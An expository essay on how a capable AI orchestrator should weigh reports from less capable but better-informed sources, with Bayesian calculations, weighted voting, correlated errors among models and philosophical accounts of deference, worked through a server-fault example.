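# When a Capable AI Should Defer to Less Capable but Better Informed Sources

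## What does it mean to be less capable but better informed?

An AI system doing a task rarely relies on its own knowledge alone. It reads documents, runs searches, checks a clock, delegates work to other AI systems and asks people questions. Many of these sources reason less well than the system does, or, like the clock, do not reason at all, but any of them may have a fact that it lacks. When a source contradicts the system's conclusion, the system can change its mind, let the source decide, or keep its conclusion. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers and researchers who study hospital teams have each examined part of this problem.

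The decision-maker is the more capable party, which receives the source's report and has to decide what to believe or do. The source is the person, tool, document or other AI that makes the report.

Suppose that customers of an online shop cannot pay, and the shop has assigned a large AI model to find the fault. This model is an orchestrator, which means it divides the job into parts, gives them to other AI agents and combines their results. It has read the shop's payment code and attributes the fault to a part that a programmer recently rewrote. One of the other agents, a subagent that runs on a small, cheap model, can read the live server log, where the server records events as they happen. The subagent reports that a configuration setting on the server is wrong. The orchestrator is far better at tracing faults through code, but only the subagent has read the log.

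A source that is less capable than an AI but better informed has worse judgement and more information, so ranking the two as stronger and weaker overall hides the difference that matters. Information is the facts and evidence a party has access to, and judgement is how well it draws conclusions from them. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga separates the two with the example of a weather forecaster. Someone who simply adopts her probability of rain defers both to her information, assuming she has all the relevant facts they have and more, and to her judgement. Elga then removes one reason for deferring at a time. In one version, the forecaster has plenty of data but is very drunk. In another, she reasons well but does not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. She puts the chance of rain at 5%, and the listener should put it higher. Elga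 does not recommend ignoring her in either case. The cloud-seeder should believe roughly what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

Elga tells this story from the cloud-seeder's point of view. From the forecaster's, it is like the server-log case, because she is the better meteorologist but an amateur knows a fact that is on none of her charts. Her skill still matters, since somebody has to work out how seeding changes the chance of rain, but she cannot apply it to a fact she has not heard. Collecting everything on her subject would not protect her either, because there is no limit to the sort of evidence that might bear on the weather, a point Elga credits to Rich Thomason.

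### Where a language model's information comes from

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a large language model as a neural network that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word. The model also learns many facts in the process. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a beginners' tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names only two sources of such a model's knowledge of the world, its training and its current context.

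A model's training data stop at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* had a cutoff of June 2026 and was released on 1 September, so it was already about two months out of date at release. A cheaper model can have a later cutoff than a more expensive one. The cutoff of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* was January 2026, while Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose price starts at a hundredth of Fable 5's. Haiku 5.5 may therefore have facts about the spring of 2026 that Fable 5 lacks.

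The context is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. Any information that is in neither the training data nor the context has to come in through a tool. A tool is software the model can call, such as a search engine, a clock or a program that opens files, and its result becomes part of the context. An agent is a language model that keeps calling tools by itself. Anthropic's phrase, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

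A model cannot deduce today's date from its training and a context that omits the date, however well it reasons. If an operator runs the same model on the same text on 5 May and again on 5 June, the model has the same information both times, but the right answer is different. Nor can a model deduce the contents of a file it has not read. Two servers can run identical payment code while only one of them has a wrong setting, and studying the code will not show which. A good reasoner can still make a good estimate (it is probably some months after the training cutoff; faults often follow recent changes), and more skill will make the estimate more accurate, but it will still be an estimate.

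Elga also gives an example of this, in which a traveller without a watch is waiting for a train that will arrive in exactly one hour if it arrives at all. The traveller starts out 50% confident that it will arrive. After fifty-five minutes, the traveller cannot tell whether the hour is up, so confidence drops to, say, 40%. The reasoning is sound, but a look at the station clock would show that the hour is not up and bring confidence back to 50%.

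*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested what year language models assume when they have no clock. The researchers asked models for the year directly, and also inferred it from grammar by having models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and noting the year at which the past tense gave way to the present or future. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the training cutoff. A prompt that named a different year changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. These were fairly small models with published weights, and a wrong verb tense doesn't show that a model would give bad advice. Still, a model can evidently repeat a date it was given without consistently treating that date as the present.

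*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on invented conversations closer to everyday use. In one, a user books a medical check-up and later returns to ask how to plan the evening. The wording was identical whether the user returned before the appointment or a month or more after it. Only the time on the clock, which the agent could consult, differed. Across five models and 940 responses, the agents reliably consulted the clock when the prompt left out the date. Many then told the user to prepare for an appointment that had already passed, in some cases after noting in their own reasoning that it had. When the researchers stated plainly that the date had passed, the error disappeared. The agents had already obtained the information they needed from the clock, so the error was a failure of judgement over a very simple inference.

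Designers of multi-agent systems deliberately give agents different information. Reid and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a central orchestrator delegating to agents that generally cannot see the whole task. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to use a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The subagent, which can run on a cheaper model, reads the material in its own context and returns only a summary. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, it also starts without the conversation history. The orchestrator therefore does not see the logs the subagent reads, and the subagent does not see what the orchestrator has learned about the code.

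The orchestrator receives a conclusion that the subagent drew from the log, so the subagent's information is already mixed with its judgement. A drunk forecaster's bulletin has the same problem. The orchestrator can ask for the decisive lines of the log or open the file itself, which removes much of the problem when it takes little effort.

### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Hayek (1945) described the general problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where he argued against the central planning of whole economies. He wrote that if one mind had all the relevant data, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But one mind never has all the data. They are scattered among individuals, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another.

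Hayek granted that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. But he argued that practically everybody has some advantage over everybody else in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Somebody may know of a half-idle machine, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty holds. Hayek complained that people regard this knowledge with a kind of contempt and rank it below theory. An orchestrator would make the same mistake if it discounted a report about a server because a small model wrote it.

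Local knowledge here means information that is tied to a place, a moment or a person and that others cannot work out by reasoning. A less capable source can become better informed in several ways, most of which involve local knowledge.

- It has access to a place. The subagent can open the server log, and a thermometer is in the room.
- Its information is more recent. A clock is the plainest case, and a small model with a later training cutoff is another.
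- It has aims that nobody else can observe. Hayek wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". A user who asks for the easiest route may want to avoid stairs, and no amount of skill with maps will reveal it.
- It has long experience of one system. A junior engineer who looks after the shop's server may remember that a certain setting goes back to its old value after every restart.
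- It saw the correct answers in training. Developers may have trained a small model on the shop's own past faults and their solutions, which a stronger model would have to reason out. Here the stronger model can sometimes catch up by thinking harder, as it cannot with a clock or an unread file.

A better-informed source's advantage is usually narrow. The subagent reports what the log shows and, at least by implication, why customers cannot pay. It is in a much better position than the orchestrator to judge the first claim. Judging the second requires connecting the setting with the failed payments, and the orchestrator may well be better at that once it accepts the first claim.

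Hayek argued that a central planner who relies on statistics has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". Statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, so the planner cannot directly take account of these differences, which may matter a great deal to a particular decision. But Hayek acknowledged that this man knows only his immediate surroundings and must somehow learn how his choice fits with everything else. In a market, Hayek thought, he can learn this from prices. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why.

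Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot applies only partly to AI systems. A subagent that reads a log can often copy the decisive line into its report, which gives the orchestrator the information too. The argument applies fully when the knowledge will not fit into a message because there is too much of it, it changes too fast, or the source cannot put it into words.

### Belief, choice and obedience

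Deference means adopting a source's view or choice in place of one's own. In ordinary speech, the word also covers obedience. In the shop example, the orchestrator adopts the subagent's view if it concludes that the setting is wrong because the subagent says so. It adopts the subagent's choice if it lets the subagent decide how to repair the server. It obeys the shop's owner if it makes no changes before morning because the owner forbids them, even though it thinks the delay is a mistake.

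Adopting someone's beliefs and handing over choices to them are closely related. *Deference Done Better* (2021), a paper in formal philosophy, proposes defining the first in terms of the second, so that to defer to someone is to prefer making any decision with their opinions rather than one's own. This definition is demanding because it covers every decision. An orchestrator may well accept what the subagent says about the setting but still choose the repair itself, since a restart could interrupt other work on the server that the subagent doesn't know about.

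The orchestrator has to obey the owner's order even if the owner understands nothing about servers, but nobody has to obey the subagent's report, however well informed the subagent is. Philosophers disagree about how similar authority over what to believe is to authority over what to do. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, which deals with expert witnesses in English law, doubts that the two are as close as the philosopher Linda Zagzebski maintains. The problem of the weaker but better informed source concerns belief and choice, not who has the right to give an AI system orders. If a line in a log is phrased as a command, the accuracy of the file does not oblige the system to obey it.

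### Ignoring a source that knows, following one that does not

The orchestrator could trust the report too little or too much. It may assume that a small model misunderstood the problem, dismiss the report, and rewrite payment code that was already correct, while customers still cannot pay. Or the subagent may have opened a test server's log by mistake, and the orchestrator, believing the report, changes a correct setting on the live server.

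Reid and colleagues list the "uncritical acceptance of flawed information" among the risks of systems with many agents, and give the example of an imaginary manufacturer. A forecasting agent that is good at spotting market trends misreads a bar chart, taking 10,500 units for 105,000. The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material it needs. The forecasting agent had the right document and still got the number wrong, so access to information is not enough to decide whom to believe.

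Always trusting whoever has seen the evidence would lead to those rush orders, while always trusting whoever reasons best would have the orchestrator rewriting code that works. Making a decision-maker more or less willing to defer mostly trades one error for the other. To reduce both errors, it has to tell the two situations apart, but they look the same at first because in each, a short report from a weaker source contradicts an explanation that seemed good.

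## How far should a weaker source's report change a stronger decision-maker's mind?

Elga puts deference to the weather forecaster into formulas, with P for the listener's probabilities and P′ for hers. A listener who simply copies her treats her as an expert, which means that for any claim H about the weather,

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H).

The upright bar stands for "given that". The cloud-seeder, whose extra information Elga calls X, should treat her as a guru:

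P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X).

The right-hand side is the probability she gives to rain on the supposition that somebody has been seeding the clouds.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer so completely. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, a sensible listener would conclude that she was crazy. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, defends deference as a simple policy for laypeople and links it to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos argues that a layperson who treats them as if they were should still expect to do better than by guessing.

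That defence assumes the listener has the weaker judgement. The orchestrator in the online shop has the stronger judgement, so it should not adopt the subagent's probabilities, even if it then updates them on its own facts. It should take the subagent's information and arrive at P(H | X, E), where E is what the log contains and P is the orchestrator's own way of weighing evidence.

Often the orchestrator receives only the subagent's verdict. It then has to treat the verdict as evidence and estimate how probable it would be if the setting were at fault, and if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the orchestrator's initial odds by this ratio, so the conclusion depends on those odds as well as the report. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has, and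 a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to only about 1%.

### The server log in numbers

Suppose either the rewritten code or the wrong setting caused the payment fault. After reading the code, the orchestrator is 80% confident that the code caused it. The subagent says the setting did. On past faults, the subagent has named the right cause 90% of the time, whichever cause it was.

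Out of 100 faults like this one, the code would cause 80 and the setting would cause 20. The subagent would wrongly name the setting in 8 of the 80 and correctly name it in 18 of the 20. So when the subagent names the setting, the code is the real cause in 8 of 26 cases, or 31%. The orchestrator's confidence in its own explanation should therefore fall from 80% to 31%.

The orchestrator starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the code. The report has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of the setting, so the odds become 9 to 4 for the setting. If the subagent were right only 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 7 to 3, and the odds would still favour the code by 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. The orchestrator would then keep its explanation but have good reason to check it before rewriting anything.

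The general rule follows directly. If the orchestrator's confidence is c and the subagent's reliability is r, the odds on the orchestrator's explanation after a contrary report are

c/(1 − c) × (1 − r)/r.

These odds fall below even exactly when r is greater than c, so the orchestrator should switch to the subagent's answer when the subagent's reliability exceeds the orchestrator's own confidence. The table gives the orchestrator's remaining confidence in the code for several values of r and c.

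| Confidence before the report | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 80% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 27% | 14% |
| 80% | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| 95% | 89% | 83% | 68% |

The orchestrator's greater skill affects this calculation only through its confidence in this case. Even if it is far better than the subagent at tracing faults, it may still have to defer, because it has not seen the log and its 80% confidence already reflects everything it could infer from the code.

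The rule assumes that the subagent is equally reliable whichever cause is true. This may well be false of small models, which might, for instance, flag any unusual setting. Suppose the subagent blames the setting in 90% of the cases where the setting is at fault, but also in 45% of the cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio of its report is then only 2 to 1, and the orchestrator should still be 67% confident that the code is at fault. If the same subagent reported that the setting was fine, the orchestrator should become 96% confident, because the subagent misses only 10% of real setting faults. A single reliability figure is misleading for a source like this, so the orchestrator has to compare its own odds with the likelihood ratio of the particular report.

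The rule also assumes that, given the true cause, the report is independent of the evidence the orchestrator has already used. If a misleading comment in the code fooled both of them, their errors would tend to coincide, and a disagreement would be stronger evidence against the orchestrator. With the same overall success rates, the 8 cases in which only the orchestrator is right might fall to 4, and the 18 in which only the subagent is right would then fall to 14, leaving the orchestrator with a 22% chance of being right when they disagree. The danger is greater if the subagent does worse on the faults where the orchestrator is confident. A subagent that is right 90% of the time in general may be right only 70% of the time just after a big code change, when the log is full of new and harmless warnings. In that situation, the formula should use 70%.

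### Confidence that the decision-maker has not earned

The orchestrator's confidence can also be wrong. Suppose it says it is 95% confident but is right only 80% of the time, a plausible error because language models often overstate their confidence. After the contrary report from the 90% subagent, it would still be 68% confident in the code and would reject the report. Had it started at 80%, it would drop to 31% and accept the report. Over a hundred such faults, the overconfident orchestrator would get 80 right, while one that deferred to the subagent would get 90.

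An orchestrator cannot tell whether it judges better than a subagent just by comparing their answers. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts, but never learn the results. If one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after enough disagreements that friend should be almost certain of being the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, since neither has learned anything about who judges well. An orchestrator makes the same mistake if it lowers its estimate of a subagent's reliability each time the two disagree. It needs to check both sets of answers against faults whose true cause was later established.

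Elga's rule is that the probability of being right in a disagreement should equal the probability one would have assigned before thinking the question through, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. The count of 8 out of 26 is an example of this rule. The circumstances can include how strange the other answer is. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates $28 each and the other $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have thought them equally good at arithmetic, but would also have thought that an answer that looked insane was probably wrong. So the first friend may favour $28. But this assessment must exclude the detailed reasoning behind the disputed answer. An AI would be using the same analysis twice if it reasoned, "My analysis of the code shows that the subagent is wrong, so it must be unreliable today."

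Elga offers no substantive answer to how anyone should estimate an advisor's competence, because it differs so much from field to field. Roussos doubts that real people could meet the demands of the full Bayesian treatment. They would need to have assigned a probability to every report that every expert might make, including reports on matters they had never considered, such as a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. A subagent that can give only two answers requires far fewer probabilities, and the decision-maker can get them from a log of past faults. With many sources that influence one another, the number of probabilities grows quickly.

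### Several sources, or one source several times

When several sources give a yes-or-no answer, the best rule under simple assumptions is a weighted vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. A member who is right with probability p should get the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

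which is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive the same weights for members who choose independently between two answers that are equally likely at the outset.

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39 and one at 70% gets 0.85. A source that is right half the time gets zero. One that is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, because an orchestrator that knew this could be right 90% of the time by believing the opposite. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, so it gives the same results as before. The orchestrator at 80% outweighs one subagent at 70% but not one at 90%. If a 70% subagent with independent evidence agreed with the orchestrator and a 90% subagent disagreed, the combined weight of the first two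 would be 2.23 against 2.20. The probability that the orchestrator's answer, the code, is correct would then be about 51%.

With just two voters, the weighted vote always follows the more reliable one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the pair is therefore right exactly as often as its better member alone. A second opinion can still improve the choice if the decision-maker's confidence varies from case to case and it knows when that confidence is low. Suppose the orchestrator is 95% confident about half of all faults and 60% confident about the rest, and both figures are accurate. Alone, it would be right 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than a subagent that is right 80% of the time. If the orchestrator keeps its own answer on the high-confidence faults and follows the subagent on the others, they will be right 87.5% of the time.

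These weights require known reliabilities, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that Nitzan and Paroush do not address what to do when the reliabilities must be estimated. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study the extreme case of two experts who have no track record and each give only a recommendation. If nothing is known about how the experts' evidence is related, no rule offers a better guarantee than always following the first expert. If their evidence is independent given the truth, it helps to ask each expert to predict the other's recommendation and, when they disagree, to follow the one who predicted better. In the worst case, this rule is right 33 percentage points less often than an ideal judge who sees all the evidence, compared with 50 points for the best fixed rule without the predictions. But tossing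 a coin whenever the experts disagree reduces the gap to 25 points, so asking for predictions is a poor substitute for a track record.

Independence is the assumption that systems of AI agents are most likely to violate. Suppose two subagents, each right 70% of the time, read the same log and both blame the setting. If the orchestrator counts their reports as independent, its confidence in its original view falls from 80% to 42%, and it changes its mind. But if the second subagent misreads whatever the first misreads, its report adds no evidence, and the orchestrator should stay at 63%, its confidence after the first report.

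Even a partial correlation between the subagents' errors can reverse the decision. In this example, the two reports outweigh the orchestrator's view only if that correlation is below about 0.21, where 0 means the subagents err independently and 1 means they always err together. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between three language models (GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model) that had to decide how betting questions had turned out. At 0.53, the two reports would lower the orchestrator's confidence in its explanation to 57%, so it should keep that explanation.

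Using models from different companies does not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

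More votes of the same kind soon stop helping. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent voters among N voters whose votes have a correlation of ρ:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent votes, and adding more would never bring the total above 2.

In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) looked for the rule with the best guaranteed result when an orchestrator doesn't know how far its sources overlap. In their example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or the flu, and a treatment helps those with Covid but harms those with the flu. Separate studies show how common a cough and a fever are in each disease, but nobody has studied the two symptoms together. Going by the cough alone guarantees an average benefit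 of 8.5 on their scale, and going by the fever alone guarantees 6.5. They prove that no rule that combines the symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. More generally, whenever there are two possible states and two possible actions, using the single best source and ignoring the others gives the best guaranteed result.

This standard is cautious because it protects against the worst possible relation between the sources. It also changes when there is more than one decision to make. If the doctors also have a second treatment, for the flu, they do best to base one decision on the cough and the other on the fever. Similarly, an orchestrator could rely on the subagent for whether the setting is wrong, and on its own analysis for whether a wrong setting would stop payments.

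An orchestrator can also count its own evidence more than once. Suppose either the code or a setting is at fault, and the orchestrator tells three subagents that the code is 80% likely to be the cause. Each subagent reads a different log that is right 70% of the time, and all three logs point to the setting. Each subagent correctly combines the orchestrator's estimate with its log and reports that the code is 63% likely to be at fault. Averaging the reports gives 63%, and multiplying their odds as if they were independent gives 83%. The right answer is 24%, because the three logs are independent evidence for the setting and the orchestrator's estimate should count only once. To find it, the orchestrator has to divide the odds in each report by its original odds of 4 to 1, multiply the results together, and then multiply by 4 to 1 once.

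Chu and Shen (2026) tested this correction in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. Each of three agents saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and an inspection report shared by all three. With two fairly small, open-weight Qwen models, the corrected calculation gave exactly the right probability for all 32 patterns of evidence. The correction requires the orchestrator to know what it told each subagent, which it can normally look up.

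### A verdict without the evidence

The calculation for the server log used only the subagent's verdict, but the log itself may be much more informative. Suppose it shows that somebody changed the setting at 14:02, and the orchestrator has a customer complaint from 13:50. The change cannot have caused a failure that came before it. The subagent has not seen the complaint, so it reasonably reports that a wrong setting is probably stopping payments. If it leaves out the time of the change, a highly reliable report will lead the orchestrator to the wrong conclusion.

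Chu and Shen give a case in which honest verdicts carry no information. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. Both types are equally common, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, whichever type it has seen. Someone who knew both facts could tell whether the connectors match, but the two reports don't help. In a fuller test with 60 combinations of orders and products, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right. The subagents, which were Qwen models, had calculated their probabilities without error, so better judgement would not have helped them.

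*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a simple example in which two experts each see a random bit (0 or 1) and must forecast whether the bits differ. Seeing only one bit doesn't help, so both experts forecast 50%. Because such cases exist, no method of combining forecasts can guarantee any improvement over having no forecasts, unless we make assumptions about how the experts' information is related.

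A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material from which the sender produced it. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, which *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies to AI agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a related result, that a network of agents with no new signals from outside cannot beat one ideal decision-maker who holds all the evidence. Messages can easily contain less than the sender's material, as in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which describes agents that split up the diagnosis of a fault and lose a finding if the worker that made it does not pass it on.

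These theorems concern ideal readers, and a real model can fail to use evidence even when it has all of it. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it found all 25. It also found all 25 when it first told the agent holding the table which entry it needed, which took a quarter of the message space. An orchestrator that suspects the timing matters may do better to ask when the setting changed than to read the whole log, though it has to think of the question.

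Raw evidence is not always more useful than recommendations. de Oliveira and colleagues show that when there are only two possible states of the world and the decision-maker does not know how its sources are related, raw evidence guarantees no higher a payoff than recommendations do. With three or more states, it can guarantee a higher one. In one of their examples, each of two sources recommends the same action whatever it observes, so the decision-maker is guaranteed a payoff of only 1.1 from the recommendations, compared with 2 from the raw evidence. The connector question has only two states, match or no match, but the result does not apply because the reader knows exactly how the facts combine. Likewise, the log is most useful to an orchestrator that has other information to connect it with, such as the time of the first complaint.

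### When the orchestrator can read the log line itself

If the subagent does pass on the evidence, its own reliability matters much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues this in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In his example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else should believe Barry much more readily. But if both then give equally good, full technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and confirms the references, Barry has at best a minor advantage.

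Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is on, the pavement is slippery with a probability of 90%, so knowing only that it is night gives a probability of 9%. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from hearing that it is night. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. Arguments stand between truth and expert opinion in the same way, because true claims tend to have good arguments and experts respond to those arguments. Hence

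P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

In the shop, the cause of the fault affects what the log records, and the log affects the subagent's verdict. Once the orchestrator has read the relevant entries, it learns little more about the cause from the verdict. It has no reason to discount those entries because a small model found them, or to accept the subagent's interpretation because the subagent read them first.

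Yudkowsky acknowledges that a source's authority always counts for something. A better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener cannot judge this from the argument alone. Some steps in an argument also rest on intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. Yudkowsky therefore gives slightly more credence to a statement about probability when it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than when it is Yudkowsky's own. But Yudkowsky also reports finding a small error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra counted for more than Jaynes's authority.

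When a subagent quotes one line from a log of many thousands, there is a considerable risk of missing counterevidence. The line may be genuine and clear, but another line, ten minutes later, may record that somebody corrected the setting. The orchestrator still depends on the subagent to have opened the right file and picked out everything that matters. It can check the file by asking for the name of the server, but to check that nothing important was left out, it has to search the log itself or have another agent do so.

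## When is it better to hand over the decision than to weigh the report?

The orchestrator could let the subagent decide what to do about the payments. *Deference Done Better*, by the philosophers Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and their co-authors, defines deference by such choices and compares it to granting a power of attorney. The source uses its own probabilities but the deferring party's aims, and that party has to agree before hearing what the source thinks.

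On an older definition, deferring to a source means adopting whatever probability it gives. This definition fails for sources that doubt themselves. Suppose an adviser is only 80% sure of being the best-informed person in the room. A listener who assumes that the adviser is the best informed must be 100% sure of it under that assumption, and so cannot adopt the adviser's 80%. Yet people can clearly rely on experts who admit that somebody else may know better.

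The new definition is equivalent to a condition on estimates called total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the decision-maker's own estimate. If the decision-maker learns that the source expects at least ten failed payments an hour, it should expect at least ten too. The paper proves that a decision-maker would hand over every decision exactly when it totally trusts the source. This also amounts to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better result on one measure, such as the widely used Brier score, which squares the errors, is not enough.

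A source's report can be excellent evidence even when the source shouldn't make the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a listener considers two possibilities equally likely, and a source always gives the true one a probability of 20%. If the source has to bet a dollar on one of them, it always loses, while a listener who hears its opinion and bets the other way always wins.

### Trusting a source about one question

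Few sources deserve total trust on everything. The orchestrator would not let the subagent rewrite the payment code just because it knows the log well. *Deference Done Better* therefore defines a local version of total trust, which limits X to quantities determined by the answer to one question. The paper conjectures that local trust in a source about a question is equivalent to willingness to let it make all decisions that depend on that question, but proves only that this willingness implies local trust.

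*Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the paper's ideas. It adds a matching condition for low estimates and illustrates the local version with a forecaster called Alice. The table converts the post's figures into a thirty-day month.

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 75% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 25% | 12 | 3 | 25% |
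| 0% | 6 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 12 of the 30 days, so a listener who has not heard the forecast should give rain a probability of 40%. When Alice says 75% or more, it rains on 9 days out of 12, or 75%. When she says 25% or less, it rains on 3 days out of 18, or 17%. She passes the test for local trust. But Alice is slightly overconfident on the days when she says exactly 75%, so the listener should then give rain a probability of 70%.

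Suppose somebody offers the listener a daily bet that wins $3 if it rains and loses $8 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 73%. A listener who goes by the 40% always declines and breaks even for the month. Alice accepts whenever she says 75% or 100%, and finishes $3 ahead. A listener who hears each forecast and corrects it accepts only on the two days when she says 100%, and finishes $6 ahead.

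The post gives the same ranking in general: updating on the source's opinion is better than letting the source decide, which is better than acting on one's prior opinion. Handing over the decision is therefore second best for a decision-maker that updates well, though it often produces the same result as updating. If the bet wins or loses $1, Alice and the listener who corrects her both finish $6 ahead, because a correction from 75% to 70% changes a decision only if the break-even point lies between those probabilities.

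In the shop, the stakes can determine whether handing over the decision is better than ignoring the report. Take again 100 faults, of which the code causes 80 and the setting 20, and a subagent that names the right cause 90% of the time. If the task is only to name the cause, handing over is better than ignoring the report. But suppose the task is to decide whether to change the setting, which gains one point if the setting is at fault and loses four if it is not, because the restart interrupts other work. A change is then worthwhile only if the setting is more than 80% likely to be at fault. The subagent is 90% sure whenever it blames the setting, so it would make the change in 26 cases, gaining 18 points and losing 32, while the orchestrator would have left the setting alone and lost nothing.

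The subagent reached its 90% without reading the code. Once the orchestrator combines the report with what it knows about the code, it should be only 69% confident that the setting is at fault. The subagent is better informed about the log, but it does not know everything the orchestrator knows, so the orchestrator cannot totally trust it about the cause of the fault.

### Reasons to hand over anyway

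Weighing every report takes effort. Correcting Alice's forecasts is worth an extra $3 a month on the $3-and-$8 bet, or ten cents a day, so a listener who values the effort at more than that should let her decide. An orchestrator that reads every subagent's evidence fills its own context, which the subagents were supposed to keep clear. Weighing reports may also be too slow. If a server is about to run out of disk space, an agent on the spot that has to wait for permission may act too late.

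Some evidence will not fit into a report. Ward discusses the philosopher John Hardwig, who points to results in mathematics and physics that rest on so much work that no one knows all the reasons for believing them. Ward also describes expertise as an acquired skill in making judgements, which usually involves more than knowing many facts. The decision-maker can still weigh a verdict based on such evidence, so the evidence does not by itself require handing over the decision. The case for handing over is stronger when the action has to follow the evidence in detail, as when an agent repairing a server must respond to each new error.

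The decision-maker may also know that it is biased in how it reads reports. Suppose a listener looks down on Alice and, on hearing her say 75%, raises its own estimate only to 45%. On the bet that wins or loses $1, this listener would accept only on the two days when Alice is certain and would finish $2 ahead, whereas Alice would have finished $6 ahead. A listener who knew the exact size of the bias could correct for it, but one who knows only that it exists does better to hand over the decision before the forecast arrives. If tests show that a model gives its subagents' reports too little weight, developers could likewise fix in advance which decisions the subagents make.

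### Does the source's view replace one's own?

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a listener's own reasons when an expert gives an opinion. On the preemption view, the expert's belief replaces them, while on the total-evidence view, the listener adds the expert's opinion to the other evidence. Linda Zagzebski defends the preemption view by adapting Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, the kind that tells people what to do. As Ward sets out the argument, if an authority is more likely to be right than I am, I will be right more often by always following it than by weighing its directives against my own reasons, because each time I overrule it I rely on the less reliable judgment.

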